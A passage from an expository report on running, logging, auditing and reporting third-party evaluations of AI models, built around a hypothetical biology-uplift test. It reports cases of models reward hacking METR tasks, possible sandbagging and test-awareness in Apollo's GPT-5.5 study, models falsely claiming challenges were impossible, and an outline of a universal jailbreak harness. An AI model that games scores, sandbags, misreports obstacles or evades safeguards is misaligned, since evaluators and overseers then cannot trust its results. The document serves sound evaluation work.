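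The Network's guidance builds on an earlier NIST document, AI 800-2, which covers automated benchmark tests of language models and agents. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced the initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The Network was still citing that draft in July. The draft's first two parts cover choosing a benchmark and running the test, as the Network's guidance does, and its third covers analysing and reporting the results.

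NIST has also planned a more general standard on AI testing, which it intends to give to the committee that represents the United States in international AI standards work. The outline, NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), prescribes no particular methods because they are changing too fast. It defines testing as determining a measurable characteristic by a specified and repeatable procedure. If Brookside can't say what procedure it followed, its 70% doesn't meet NIST's definition of a test result. NIST treats testing as one method of evaluation among many, alongside interviews and other qualitative work. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft four-stage method that NIST added in August 2026 for organisations that want to build their own assessments. Evaluators still have to turn to the Network for a list of files to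 keep.

### From the objective to the protocol

Brookside's first record is a page stating why it is running the test and what it wants to measure. Alder needs to decide whether Alder-3 requires stronger protections, and Brookside will measure how well the model can explain, from a written account, why a piece of laboratory work failed. Researchers call the ability being tested the construct. The Network advises evaluators to define the construct precisely, list what it excludes, and measure its parts separately. Brookside's page should say that the test doesn't cover manual skill or project planning. If some questions include a photograph, Brookside should score them separately from the rest, because a model that misreads the picture may still understand the biology.

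The objective also determines what kind of score to report. In comments on the AI 800-2 draft, researchers at Princeton University argued that accuracy is not enough and asked NIST to make reliability a separate objective. A model that answers each question correctly half the time may have the same average score as one that always answers the same half of the questions correctly. The second would be a much better guide for a beginner whose questions fell in that half.

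The second record gives the reasons for choosing the benchmark. Suppose a university group wrote the 200 questions and shares them privately with a few evaluators. Brookside should read the questions, note what the group claims they measure, and say whether it agrees. It should note whether the questions are still hard enough, because once every leading model scores about 95%, evaluators can no longer use the test to tell the models apart. Another possible problem is that a model has seen the questions in training. DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that NIST's draft recommends canary strings, unique character sequences that evaluators place in a test so they can later check whether a model has learned it.

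A score also needs a baseline for comparison. The university group gave the same questions to trained technicians, who averaged 75%, and Brookside adopts that figure as its threshold. The Network wants such baselines to be statistically sound too. If only six technicians took the test, a different six could easily have averaged 70% or 80%.

Brookside should also explain why it automated the grading. The Network warns that automation can push evaluators towards whatever is easy to score by machine. For instance, an automated grader can reliably check whether an answer names the faulty step, but may be poor at judging whether a beginner could follow the explanation. If Brookside scores only whether the step is named, it should record in its file that it also considered scoring whether a beginner could follow the explanation.

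The third record is the protocol, the full set of procedures for the test. Brookside should preregister it, which means fixing the plan before collecting any data. In the Network's description, evaluators review and approve both the planned experiments and draft reports of the results before they start work with the model. Brookside can leave blanks for the numbers in its draft report and write one conclusion for a score clearly below 75%, one for a score clearly above it, and one for a score too close to call. This would make it much harder to decide afterwards that 70% is reassuring. If the plan changes, Brookside should add dated amendments and leave the original text alone. It could also send a copy to someone outside the organisation, who could later confirm the date.

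### Elicitation and the three sets of questions

Before the final test, Brookside has to find prompts and settings that bring out what Alder-3 can do. The Network recommends that evaluators divide their questions into three sets with no overlap: two to five questions for exploring the model's behaviour by hand, 70% to 80% for tuning the prompts and settings, and the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score. Brookside allocates its 200 questions at random, with 4 for exploration, 146 for tuning and 50 for the final test, and saves the list. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb because the number of questions in each set usually matters more than the share.

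The elicitation log records every change, the reason for it and its effect. Brookside might first record that it switched to the helpful-only version because the ordinary model refused many of the tuning questions. Later, Brookside finds that a length limit has been cutting answers short, and raises it. A higher setting for reasoning effort (how much the model works through a problem before answering) then increases the tuning score from 61% to 68%. The log should also include failures, because someone who sees only the winning prompt can't tell whether Brookside tried two prompts or two hundred, and a low score after two attempts is weak evidence of the model's limits.

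How similar prompts should be across models depends on the purpose of the test. The Network says that marking should always be the same, so that differences in scores come from the answers and not the markers. But a prompt that suits Alder-3 may work badly on a competitor's model. Brookside should tune a prompt for each model if it wants to know the most each can do, and use the same prompt for all of them if it wants to know how they respond to the same customer.

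Brookside must not use the final 50 questions for any of this. The Network calls tuning on the questions used for the final result one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Suppose Brookside tries ten prompts, and with any of them Alder-3 would get 70% of such questions right in the long run. On a set of 50 questions, some prompts will do better than others by luck. If the luck were independent for each prompt, the best of the ten would score about 80% on average, and Brookside would report that Alder-3 was above the technicians' level when it was really below. In practice Brookside would test all ten prompts on the same questions, so their scores would rise and fall together and the error would be smaller, but the best score would still be too high. If Brookside instead picks the best prompt on the tuning questions and tests it once on the final 50, the luck that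 helped that prompt win doesn't affect the final score.

### How much 50 questions can show

Alder-3 gets 35 of the final 50 questions right, a score of 70%. The standard error, a measure of how much such a score would typically vary from one random set of questions to another, is

√(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.065, or about 6.5 percentage points.

A 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors either side of the score, in this case from about 57% to 83%. The 75% threshold lies well inside that range, so Brookside can't say whether Alder-3 is above or below the technicians' level. It should use the third of its draft conclusions.

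More questions would narrow the interval, but slowly. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many questions. The table assumes that the score stays at 70% and that Brookside keeps a quarter of its questions for the final test.

| Final questions | Questions needed in all | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
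| 50 | 200 | 6.5 points | 57% to 83% |
| 100 | 400 | 4.6 points | 61% to 79% |
| 200 | 800 | 3.2 points | 64% to 76% |
| 400 | 1,600 | 2.3 points | 66% to 74% |

Even 200 final questions would leave the 75% threshold just inside the interval. Brookside would need roughly 325 to exclude it, and specialists take a long time to write good questions about laboratory work. Brookside could instead move 100 questions from tuning to the final test, which would cut the error to 3.7 points. But that would leave only 46 questions for finding a good prompt, and a poor prompt could make Alder-3 look weaker than it is.

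Asking the same 50 questions several times takes less work than adding new ones, and the Network recommends repeated trials. They reduce the effect of luck on each answer, but they can't show whether the 50 questions happened to be easy. Repetition is enough if Brookside wants to know how Alder-3 does on these questions, but it needs more questions to support a claim about laboratory problems of this kind in general. The questions should also be varied, because ten about the same failed experiment provide much less information than ten about different experiments. The simple formula above ignores this difference.

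In its report AI 800-3, NIST applied generalised linear mixed models, a family of statistical methods that can account for differences between questions, to 22 leading language models on three benchmarks. In many cases these methods measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques do. Even with these methods, a test needs enough questions to support the claim based on it.

An evaluator who runs repeated trials must also choose how to combine the answers. Suppose Brookside asks each question five times and Alder-3 has a 70% chance of being right each time. If Brookside counts a question as passed when at least one answer is right, the score will be above 99%. If it requires all five to be right, the score will be about 17%. The first rule might suit a user who can recognise a good answer, and the second a user who has to trust whatever comes back. An evaluator who chooses the rule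 after seeing the results can make the same model look strong or weak, so the protocol should state the rule in advance.

### Code, settings and logs

Brookside's code sends the questions to Alder-3, collects the answers and passes them to the grader. The Network advises evaluators to number each version of their code, changing the number one way for a new design and another way for a small repair. They should also store the commit hash, a string of characters that identifies the exact state of the code. If Brookside writes only that it used "the March script", and someone edited that script in April, nobody can be sure which version produced the score.

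Testers should also record the run settings, including the model version, the company that served it, the prompt template, the scoring rules, whether the safeguards were on, and the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word. If they used any trick to get round a refusal, they should record the method and its effect.

The largest files are the logs. The Network wants evaluators to keep both task logs, which show the questions and the model's answers, and judge logs, which show how the grader marked them. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, specify that judge logs should include what the grader received, the rubric (its marking instructions) and its decision. A grader can make mistakes just as the tested model can, and without its log, nobody can find out why it rejected a particular answer. Many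 evaluators think of the grader as a tool and save only its verdict.

Each run also needs a label that marks it as debugging, tuning or final scoring. The Network advises evaluators to begin with small runs and check that the logs are saving properly before paying for a full one, so Brookside may end up with forty runs in a folder. If three unlabeled runs cover the final 50 questions, an auditor will reasonably wonder whether Brookside ran the test three times and published the score it preferred.

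Debugging notes record what went wrong and what Brookside did about it. During tuning, for example, staff notice that the grader rejects correct answers that use an abbreviation. They fix the rubric, give it a new version number and mark the tuning answers again. Other faults are harder to see. A provider may serve a degraded model, perhaps because of a software error or because it has reduced the precision of the model's numbers to save computing. The Network suggests using the exploratory questions to check that results roughly match published scores. With four questions, that check would reveal only a severe fault, so Brookside would do better to use its 146 tuning questions.

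If someone finds a fault after the final run, Brookside needs a correction record that includes the original score and describes the fault. It should then apply the repair to every answer. Suppose the grader rejected two correct answers because of the abbreviation. Changing only those two would raise the score to 74%, but the new rubric might also be stricter on other answers and lower the score. People tend to look for errors where a result surprises them, so correcting answers one at a time will bias the score towards what they expected.

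Laws will set minimum periods for keeping some of these records. California's ten-year rule will apply to the evidence behind a covered audit, and an evaluator whose score becomes part of that evidence should plan to keep its records for a similar period. MeriTalk reports that NIST plans to examine how logging should change for AI systems and may update SP 800-92, its guide to managing logs.

### What evaluators find when they read the logs

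Brookside's logs contain 50 short answers, which one person can read in a day. Tests of agents can produce thousands of pages for each task, and reading them has changed the conclusions drawn from some well-known benchmarks. Kirgis and colleagues examined one in which an AI agent has to help a simulated airline customer while following the airline's policy. The agent passes a task only if it would succeed on five attempts out of five. They looked at results from 13 agents, starting with tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks on which the more capable agents did relatively badly. They had language models review the transcripts, then checked each doubtful task themselves.

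Kirgis and colleagues found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the official answer contradicted the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. With the faulty tasks removed, the average score rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Part of that rise comes from removing tasks that the agents almost always failed. The two averages imply a pass rate of only 1.6% on those tasks, and removing them would raise the average whether they were faulty or just hard, so the result depends on the manual check. They later learned that another team had already found many of the same faults, which makes the finding more convincing.

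A biology evaluator should worry about errors that understate a model's abilities, because they can make a dangerous model look safe. Kirgis and colleagues list other cases. A scoring bug in one set of software tasks led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%, and overly strict marking in another benchmark underestimated Claude Opus 4.5 by 17%. Logs can also reveal errors that overstate a model's abilities, such as when an agent finds the answers online.

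*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes how to do this kind of reading systematically. Staff at the British and American government institutes wrote it with researchers from METR, RAND, Princeton, Cambridge and the software group Meridian Labs. An evaluator first decides what the analysis is for, organises the logs into a database, and reads some of them by hand. The evaluator then turns the general question into one that can be answered by counting particular signs, builds a "scanner" to look for those signs, checks the scanner against human judgement, and uses the results. A scanner may be a simple word search or a language model with instructions.

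Their example shows why reading transcripts comes before scanning them automatically. The researchers gave models 40 hacking challenges, ten times each, and the scores were lower than they expected. When they read some of the failed attempts, they found models refusing to take steps they called "too dangerous". The researchers searched the rest for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry", but the models had refused in too many different ways for this to work. So they had a language model sort each transcript into one of four categories, from no refusal to complete refusal. On a sample labelled by hand by a researcher, it chose the right category 99% of the time. While checking the results, they also noticed models giving up and claiming a challenge was impossible, so they rewrote the definition of an indirect refusal to include this.

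The 99% applies to a fairly clear-cut question, and one researcher supplied the labels. A scanner for something subtler, such as whether a biology answer would really help a beginner, would need labels from several specialists, who would often disagree. Dubois and colleagues recommend that human markers don't see the scanner's output before marking, and that evaluators check a sample of transcripts in which the scanner found nothing. They warn that scanners sometimes report things that aren't in the transcript, or begin doing the task themselves. Requiring the scanner to cite the relevant passage reduces the first problem. They don't know how large a validation sample should be, or how much a scanner's results vary when it is run twice on the same logs.

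For a first reading, they suggest choosing transcripts that are likely to be revealing. Brookside might pick answers that only just passed or failed, questions on which Alder-3 gave different answers on different attempts, and cases where it failed an easy question after solving a harder one. It should also include a random sample, because reading only unusual cases would give a distorted picture of the test.

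### An auditor follows the 70% back to its source

In September, Pell & Marsh asks Brookside to show where the 70% came from. Brookside's index links the figure to a single run labelled as final. The folder contains 50 answers and 50 grader decisions, and the auditor counts 35 marked correct. The settings file gives the commit hash, so the auditor can open the right version of the code and confirm that the scoring rule matches the protocol, which has an earlier date. The auditor then searches the tuning runs for the 50 final questions. If any appear there, the score is probably too high. If none do, the auditor has checked the arithmetic and the order of events but must still check whether the marking was right.

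It hires a virologist for that. The virologist marks 20 of the answers without seeing the grader's decisions. The auditor chooses ten that the grader accepted and ten that it rejected, because checking only accepted answers could lower the score but never raise it. The virologist rejects two of the first ten and accepts one of the second. If the same proportions hold throughout, about 28 of the 35 accepted answers and one or two of the 15 rejected ones should have been accepted, and the true score is about 59%. A sample of 20 is too small to rely on, but this result is a good reason to have the virologist mark all 50.

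The auditor can then use the judge log to explain the difference. Perhaps the rubric allowed credit for any answer that named the faulty step, even if the model gave the wrong cause. Brookside could then correct the rubric and mark the answers again. Or perhaps the rubric was clear and the grader applied it inconsistently, in which case Brookside needs a better grader. If Brookside saved only the marks, the auditor would know that the score was doubtful but couldn't tell which fault had caused it, or whether other scores from the same grader had the same problem.

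Finally, the auditor reruns part of the test, putting 20 of the final questions to Alder-3 with the original settings. The model got 14 of them right in March and now gets 12. A drop of two could easily be chance, so the auditor looks at individual questions. If four answers changed from right to wrong and two from wrong to right, the drop needs little explanation. But if six answers had changed, all from right to wrong, the score would have fallen to 8 and the auditor should investigate, because chance alone would make all six changes go the same way only about 3% of the time.

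A likely cause would be a change in the system under test. The Network cautions that different providers may serve the same model with materially different abilities, and that a provider may change its configuration in ways that are not obvious from the average score. Alder may also have updated Alder-3 or withdrawn the version that Brookside tested. The auditor would then be testing a different system, so a different result would neither confirm nor refute the March score. Brookside can reduce this risk by asking Alder, in the original contract, to keep the tested version available for an agreed period. If Alder refuses, an auditor will have only the logs and the second marking as evidence.

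The auditor should not expect identical answers even if nothing has changed. Even with the temperature at zero, when a model should always choose its most likely next word, replies to the same question vary, partly because of how providers group requests for processing. Comparing scores therefore makes more sense than comparing wording. If Brookside asked each question five times in March, its logs would also show how much the answers normally vary, and the auditor could judge whether September's results fall within that range.

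Some developers and benchmark designers will object to letting anyone see the logs, which may contain trade secrets, personal data or questions that future models could learn. Kirgis and colleagues propose removing identifying details and giving independent evaluators controlled access to the rest. For biology, the answers may be hazardous, so the auditor would have to read them on a secure system under the same rules as Brookside's markers. That slows the work, but the auditor can check the arithmetic, settings and dates anywhere because they contain nothing dangerous.

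### What a small evaluator can afford

All this takes time that a small organisation could spend on more tests. The objection is strongest for agents. In the hacking test that Dubois and colleagues describe, each of the 400 attempts could use up to 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text), so the complete logs could have reached a billion tokens. An evaluator that uses a language model to scan them will have to pay for that, probably several times over as it improves the scanner, and then check the scanner, whose mistakes may resemble those of the original grader. On a fixed budget, the money might seem better spent on extra questions.

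Kirgis and colleagues reply that checking a transcript for one specific behaviour is much easier than doing the task, so a model that is unreliable as an agent can still be useful for reading transcripts. They also argue that reading a few logs closely reveals more than additional runs would. They don't directly compare the costs, but the airline benchmark supports their second point. Half of its 50 tasks were faulty, and running all 50 another thousand times would have produced a very precise average that still included the faulty tasks.

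The Network says it doesn't know which practices an evaluator with little money should put first, or whether a cheaper version of a test counts as good practice. In UK AISI's summary, France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security advises evaluators to establish first which decision the work will inform, who will make it, and what result would change the next step. It also advises them to begin with a light test to see whether there is anything to pursue, and to state the limitations in their report. If Alder only wants to know whether to pay for a study with volunteers, Brookside could start with 20 questions. A score of 2 or 19 would probably be enough to decide, and Brookside could save the longer test for a score in between.

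The French advice is about which tests to run, but the same reasoning applies to records. Brookside should prioritize the records it could not recreate later: the dated protocol, the list of which questions went into which set, the settings, and the complete task and judge logs. Most of these cost almost nothing to keep. If Alder-3 answered all 200 questions five times at 2,000 words an answer, the text would take up about 12 megabytes, less than a few minutes of video, although hazardous answers would need more expensive storage. Detailed analysis of the logs can wait until someone has a reason to doubt the score and the money to investigate.

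## What an evaluation report must disclose

Pell & Marsh can open Brookside's files and trace a score back to the answers behind it. A hospital, an insurer or a journalist has only the report, and often only Alder's one-sentence summary of the test in its release document. Suppose that summary reads, "Extensive independent testing confirmed that Alder-3 does not give beginners meaningful help with biology." A reader can't tell from this what Brookside tested, how hard it tried, or what result would have led to the opposite conclusion, and so can't check whether the claim is true.

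In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (29 May 2026), OpenAI asks evaluators to state which claim they set out to test and to give their evidence that the result is valid.

### Matching the test to the claim

OpenAI sorts claims into three kinds. Capability claims are about what a model can do, safeguard claims are about how well its protections hold, and comparison claims are about how the model compares with others. Each kind needs a different harness, which is the software around a model during a test, including its prompts, tools, memory, retries and control logic.

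| Claim | Suitable harness | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: "Alder-3 can diagnose failed laboratory work" | The strongest set-up that a capable user could reasonably put together | Tools, elicitation, budget and cost, and why the set-up is a fair stand-in for real use |
| Safeguard strength: "Alder-3's filters stop people from getting this help" | One that produces the strongest credible attack by the kind of adversary in question | The adversary, the safeguards in force, the method of attack, the harness and the effort allowed |
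| Comparison: "Alder-3 is better at this than its rivals" | One shared harness, or a fixed set chosen beforehand, with the same tasks, scoring and budget | The shared conditions, what each model cost to run, and known limitations |

Using a result from one kind of test to support another kind of claim can mislead readers. In OpenAI's cybersecurity exercises, GPT-5.5 did better with a harness that used compaction, which preserves the relevant parts of a long task as the record grows. An evaluator comparing five models could reasonably leave compaction out for all of them, but GPT-5.5's score would then be too low to estimate what the model can do.

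A safeguard test has to match the skill and resources of the attacker that the report makes claims about. Testers at Britain's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single way past its safeguards that worked on all the malicious cybersecurity requests OpenAI had given them. They then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that kept applying the jailbreak throughout a long task. A tester who had only typed requests by hand could have reported how the safeguards hold up against casual misuse, but not against an expert. OpenAI also warns of the opposite mistake, giving testers an unrealistically large budget, which makes a problem look more likely or more severe than it is.

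The advice doesn't cover claims about how a model tends to behave, such as whether it would deceive its developer. OpenAI says researchers first need to understand how harnesses affect those tests. The omission is a large gap because most of the outside assessments OpenAI agreed to in November concern such behaviour.

### How much computing the evaluator paid for

Even with the right harness, a score depends on how many tokens the model can use. OpenAI cites tests in which the AI Security Institute raised the limit for long simulated network attacks from 10 million to 100 million tokens. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest limit.

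The institute has since found the same pattern in other fields, including software engineering and mathematics. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, about 8% of its narrower cybersecurity tasks were solved only when models had at least 10 million tokens. The institute also estimated time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the leading models had an 80% chance of completing cybersecurity tasks that take a person roughly 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they had the same chance of completing 14-hour tasks. Longer tasks require more tokens, so a small budget cuts them off first, and a reader may mistake the failures for a lack of ability.

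Evaluators should report scores at several token budgets. If the score is still climbing at the largest budget, it is only a lower bound on the model's capability. If it has levelled off, more tokens probably wouldn't help, although a better harness still might.

The computing budget matters less on some tests. On HealthBench, a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget, and AISI thinks extra computing does little where a model can't check its own work. Brookside's questions may be similar, because Alder-3 has no laboratory in which to test its answers. Brookside could run a small test of this by raising the limit on the tuning questions and seeing whether the score changes.

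A report that gives a low success rate should also give the average cost of a success, because repeated attempts may be affordable. If an agent completes a harmful task in 5% of attempts and each attempt costs $20, someone who kept trying would pay about $400 on average for a success. OpenAI suggests considering this figure wherever evaluators can measure success across repeated attempts. The figure is less informative in biology, where a beginner might be unable to tell which of twenty answers is the good one.

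### Checking that the score is real

OpenAI lists five hazards that can distort a score. Reward hacking and contamination raise it, refusals and sandbagging lower it, and broken tasks can do either.

A model is reward hacking when it gets credit through a shortcut. If Brookside's grader accepts any answer that names the faulty step, Alder-3 could score well by naming every step in the procedure. METR found a more serious case when it tested GPT-5.4. According to OpenAI, the first count of the model's successes implied a time horizon of roughly 13 hours at a 50% success rate. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours when METR excluded them.

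Correcting scores for suspicious runs depends on people's judgement, so readers need to know how the evaluator did it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR usually flags suspicious runs using language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review the flagged runs before METR decides on any change to the scores.

The result for the later model GPT-5.6 Sol depended on the scoring rule. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. R&D World reports three estimates of the model's time horizon. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, which is its standard rule, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Discarding the attempts removed the data for several long tasks and gave an estimate of 71 hours,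 with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these estimates a robust measurement.

The standard rule of counting every cheat as a failure is a problem for safety purposes because it can make a model look less capable than it is, since the model might also have been able to do the task honestly. Counting cheats as successes, however, credits the model with work it didn't do. If METR had published only the 11.3-hour figure, readers would have taken it for an ordinary result.

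Brookside should report that the ordinary version of Alder-3 refused 60 of the 200 questions. It should also say whether it repeated those questions on a helpful-only version.

Contamination occurs when a model has seen the questions in training or can look up the answers during the test. ISED, Canada's industry department, recommends that evaluators never publish a benchmark in full, so that they can compare a model's scores on the public and private parts. If Alder-3 got 85% on the public questions and 60% on equally hard private ones, it had probably seen the public ones. ISED thinks the private part has to be large, because a developer can use released questions to generate similar ones for training. Evaluators still disagree about how large it should be. OpenAI adds a check for whether the model reproduces details of a task before solving it.

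Broken tasks include those with wrong official answers, missing files or unreliable software, and those whose designers accidentally left the solution where the model could find it. Half of the tasks in the airline benchmark that Kirgis and colleagues examined were broken, so a report should say how many tasks the evaluator checked and how many it removed. It should also say whether the evaluator checked only tasks the model had failed, since that would tend to raise the score.

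Sandbagging is the hardest of the five to rule out, because a model that did it well would produce a believable low score. Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 a reason to sandbag by leading it to believe that high scores might cause its developer to remove the ability or block the release. OpenAI reports that the model still scored 100% on two sets of questions and 99.6% on another task. However, Apollo also read the model's reasoning and found moderate or stronger signs that the model recognised a test of its alignment in 52% of these samples and in none of the comparison samples.

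A model that suspects someone is testing its honesty has a reason to be honest. GPT-5.5's high scores are good evidence that it didn't sandbag in Apollo's test, but weaker evidence about what it would do if it didn't suspect a test. Apollo could discover the model's suspicion only because OpenAI let it see the model's reasoning. An evaluator without that access should say so next to any statement that it found no sandbagging.

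### Where OpenAI's advice falls short

OpenAI wants future standards to require evaluation reports to describe the claim, the content of the tasks, the system tested, the budget, the elicitation methods and the validity checks, as far as security and confidentiality allow. The company is advising on tests of its own products, but one reason to take its advice seriously is that much of it runs against OpenAI's immediate interest, since stronger elicitation makes a model look more dangerous.

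Other parts suit OpenAI better. It asks outside evaluators of capabilities to run its models at least once through Codex, which is reasonable because many customers will use the models that way. But an evaluator that used only Codex would depend on OpenAI for both the model and the harness used to test it. Running a second, independent harness and reporting both scores would be safer.

The list also omits who paid for the work, who approved the text, and what the evaluator requested but didn't get. METR disclosed some of this in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. It listed the versions of the model and the documents that OpenAI had provided, and said that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. Because METR disclosed this requirement, which a description of the harness wouldn't have revealed, readers can allow for it when they weigh METR's conclusions.

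These omissions could last, because OpenAI hopes its advice will shape formal standards. OpenAI says in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* that it helped found the Appia Foundation, which will write specifications for outside assessors to use. Evaluators have good reason to press for the missing items before the wording is final.

### STREAM, a checklist for biology and chemistry

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a more demanding list for chemical and biological tests, with 28 criteria for reporting benchmark results in the documents that developers publish with new models. The team that wrote it included staff of METR and SecureBio and consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

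| Category | Criteria | What a reader should be able to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Who might misuse the model, what score would cause concern, and what a typical question looks like |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | How many questions there were, who wrote the answer key, and how reliable the marking was |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Which version the evaluator tested, with which safeguards, and how hard it tried |
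| Model performance | 3 | The score, its uncertainty, and how it changed under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How people did on the same test, or why there is no human comparison |
| Results interpretation | 5 | What the developer concluded, what would have changed its mind, and who disagreed |

Some criteria are alternatives. Brookside used a language model to mark the answers, so it can skip the three criteria on human markers. It also has baseline scores from human technicians, so it can skip the two on missing baselines, which leaves 23 criteria that apply.

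Each criterion has a minimum requirement and a fuller one. A report that meets both gets 1 point, one that meets only the minimum gets half a point, and anything less gets nothing. For statistical uncertainty, the minimum is a measure such as a 95% confidence interval, and full credit also requires the number of runs. If Brookside gave the interval but not the number of runs, it would get half a point. It would get nothing for the number of runs alone, because that doesn't meet the minimum.

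McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion that applies. This is strict, but a high average could hide a serious omission. Brookside's report might meet 22 of its 23 criteria but not mention whether Alder's filters were on, and then nobody could interpret the evaluation score.

The information also has to appear in the developer's own document. If the university group described its technicians in a separate paper, Alder would get no credit for those details unless it repeated them. Repeating them is a small nuisance, but few readers would look for the paper.

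In its first category, STREAM asks evaluators to say whether a score could "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability, and whether they decided this before the test. A model that does badly on an easy multiple-choice test very probably lacks the ability, but one that does well may only be good at multiple-choice tests, so the evaluator needs stronger evidence. Alder could therefore stop investigating after a low score on such a test, but it couldn't treat a high score as proof of danger.

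The last category covers decisions that developers seldom discuss in public. Developers should say how long their staff had to consider the results before release, whether anyone disagreed, and what evidence would have changed their conclusion. They should also predict how much better the model might do in the next few months as people find new ways to use it. Brookside has an advantage here because it wrote three possible conclusions before the test and can print all of them.

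McCaslin and colleagues also give a reason to test a model both with and without its safeguards. The training that removes refusals can damage other abilities, so the version without safeguards (the "helpful-only" version) may not show the most a model can do, although evaluators usually assume it does. In two chemical and biological tests of an earlier OpenAI model, the version with safeguards scored higher.

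STREAM measures how well a test is reported, not how good the test is, so a developer could get full marks for frankly describing a poor one. It doesn't cover uplift studies or attempts to break safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues call it version 1 and expect to revise it. They also suggest that outside evaluators fill in the parts they know best. Brookside would then write the published description of its questions and marking, and Alder would describe the model and the release decision.

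### How three developers' reports scored

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports for being among the most detailed available.

In OpenAI's report, the description of one test met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly, and the description of another met 8 of 22. The best-described test in Anthropic's report met 11 of 23, and the best in Google's met 5 of 19. At least one report earned partial or full credit on 16 of the 23 criteria in the overall comparison, so each company could have improved its report a good deal by copying the others. No company gave an example question, fully described its elicitation, or stated concretely what would have overturned its conclusion.

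Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. They disclose that the experts took a harder version of the virology test than the model did, which makes the model look better than it should. Still, readers can learn more about a model's danger from even a rough comparison with humans than from its improvement over its predecessor.

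OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, using a format in which the model picks one correct answer. The equal scores suggested no progress. SecureBio later tested both models in its recommended format, which requires the model to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. SecureBio hadn't yet published that recommendation when OpenAI reported its results, but OpenAI could have warned that the easier format might hide a difference.

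Anthropic described a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons without showing any of the questions. Readers couldn't tell whether they tested recall of facts or planning, which imply very different levels of risk. One example with the hazardous parts redacted would have made this clear.

Three reports are a small sample, and they describe models that developers have long since replaced. All three graders had helped to create STREAM. As precautions, two of them assessed most tests separately before the group compared notes, and they sent their assessments to the companies for comment. They had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time. A new round of grading by people who had no part in the standard would be a better guide to practice in 2026.

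### What to leave out, and for whom

ISED names three kinds of material that evaluators may need to withhold from a biology report: test data with dangerous content, successful methods of bypassing a model's safeguards, and questions that would lose their value if a model trained on them. The department still wants openness to be the default. If evaluators can't publish a set of questions, they should explain how they made and checked it, and perhaps include harmless invented examples.

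ISED also distinguishes three audiences. The public needs enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as government institutes can receive sensitive material under controls, and developers may need the details of a weakness to fix it. Giving all non-public readers the same confidential version would be a mistake, because the developer and the auditor need different information. Alder should be told about a weakness in its filters immediately, but it shouldn't receive the test questions, which it could use for training.

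Brookside could therefore publish a short report and keep a confidential annex for auditors:

| Material | In the public report | In the annex |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Number, subject areas, who wrote and checked them, one redacted example | All 200, with the answer key |
| Answers | Scores, refusals and common kinds of error | The full text, on a secure system |
| Prompts and settings | Model version, safeguards, tools and budget | Exact prompts and code |
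| Ways past safeguards | Whether the testers succeeded and how much effort it took | The method, which Alder also receives |
| Alder's trade secrets | Whether the conclusion depends on them | What Brookside saw and when |

Each public claim should include the number of the annex entry that supports it. Suppose the public report has the sentence "Two specialists checked the answer key and removed nine questions", with a reference to entry 4. Pell & Marsh opens entry 4, finds the nine questions and the specialists' reasons for removing them, and asks another biologist whether the reasons are sound. It can then state publicly that it has checked the claim, without revealing any of the questions.

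STREAM (McCaslin et al.) applies the same principle. A developer loses no points for leaving out a sensitive detail if it gives the detail to an independent body and prints a statement from that body. A useful statement would include the reviewer's name, the entries the reviewer read, what the reviewer reran, and what remains in doubt. "An outside expert has reviewed the annex" is as uninformative as Alder's original sentence.

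Alder might also use the annex to hide an embarrassing result, by calling it a security risk and asking Brookside to move it there. Brookside can make this harder by marking every omission in the public report and stating its general subject, the reason for it, who asked for it and whether it affects the conclusion. Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI already lets Apollo explain how redactions affect its findings.

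Readers also need to know that nobody has rewritten the annex since publication. When Brookside publishes its report, it could include a hash of the annex, a short string of characters computed from the file. Changing even one word of the annex would produce a different string, so an auditor who receives it two years later can confirm that it is the original. The hash can't show that the annex was accurate, so the auditor still has to read it. Brookside should also deposit a copy with an organization that will outlast the project, such as a government institute, and keep the underlying logs for as long as the law requires.

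### Rewriting Alder's sentence

Alder wrote that "extensive independent testing confirmed that Alder-3 does not give beginners meaningful help with biology". A version that a reader could check would be:

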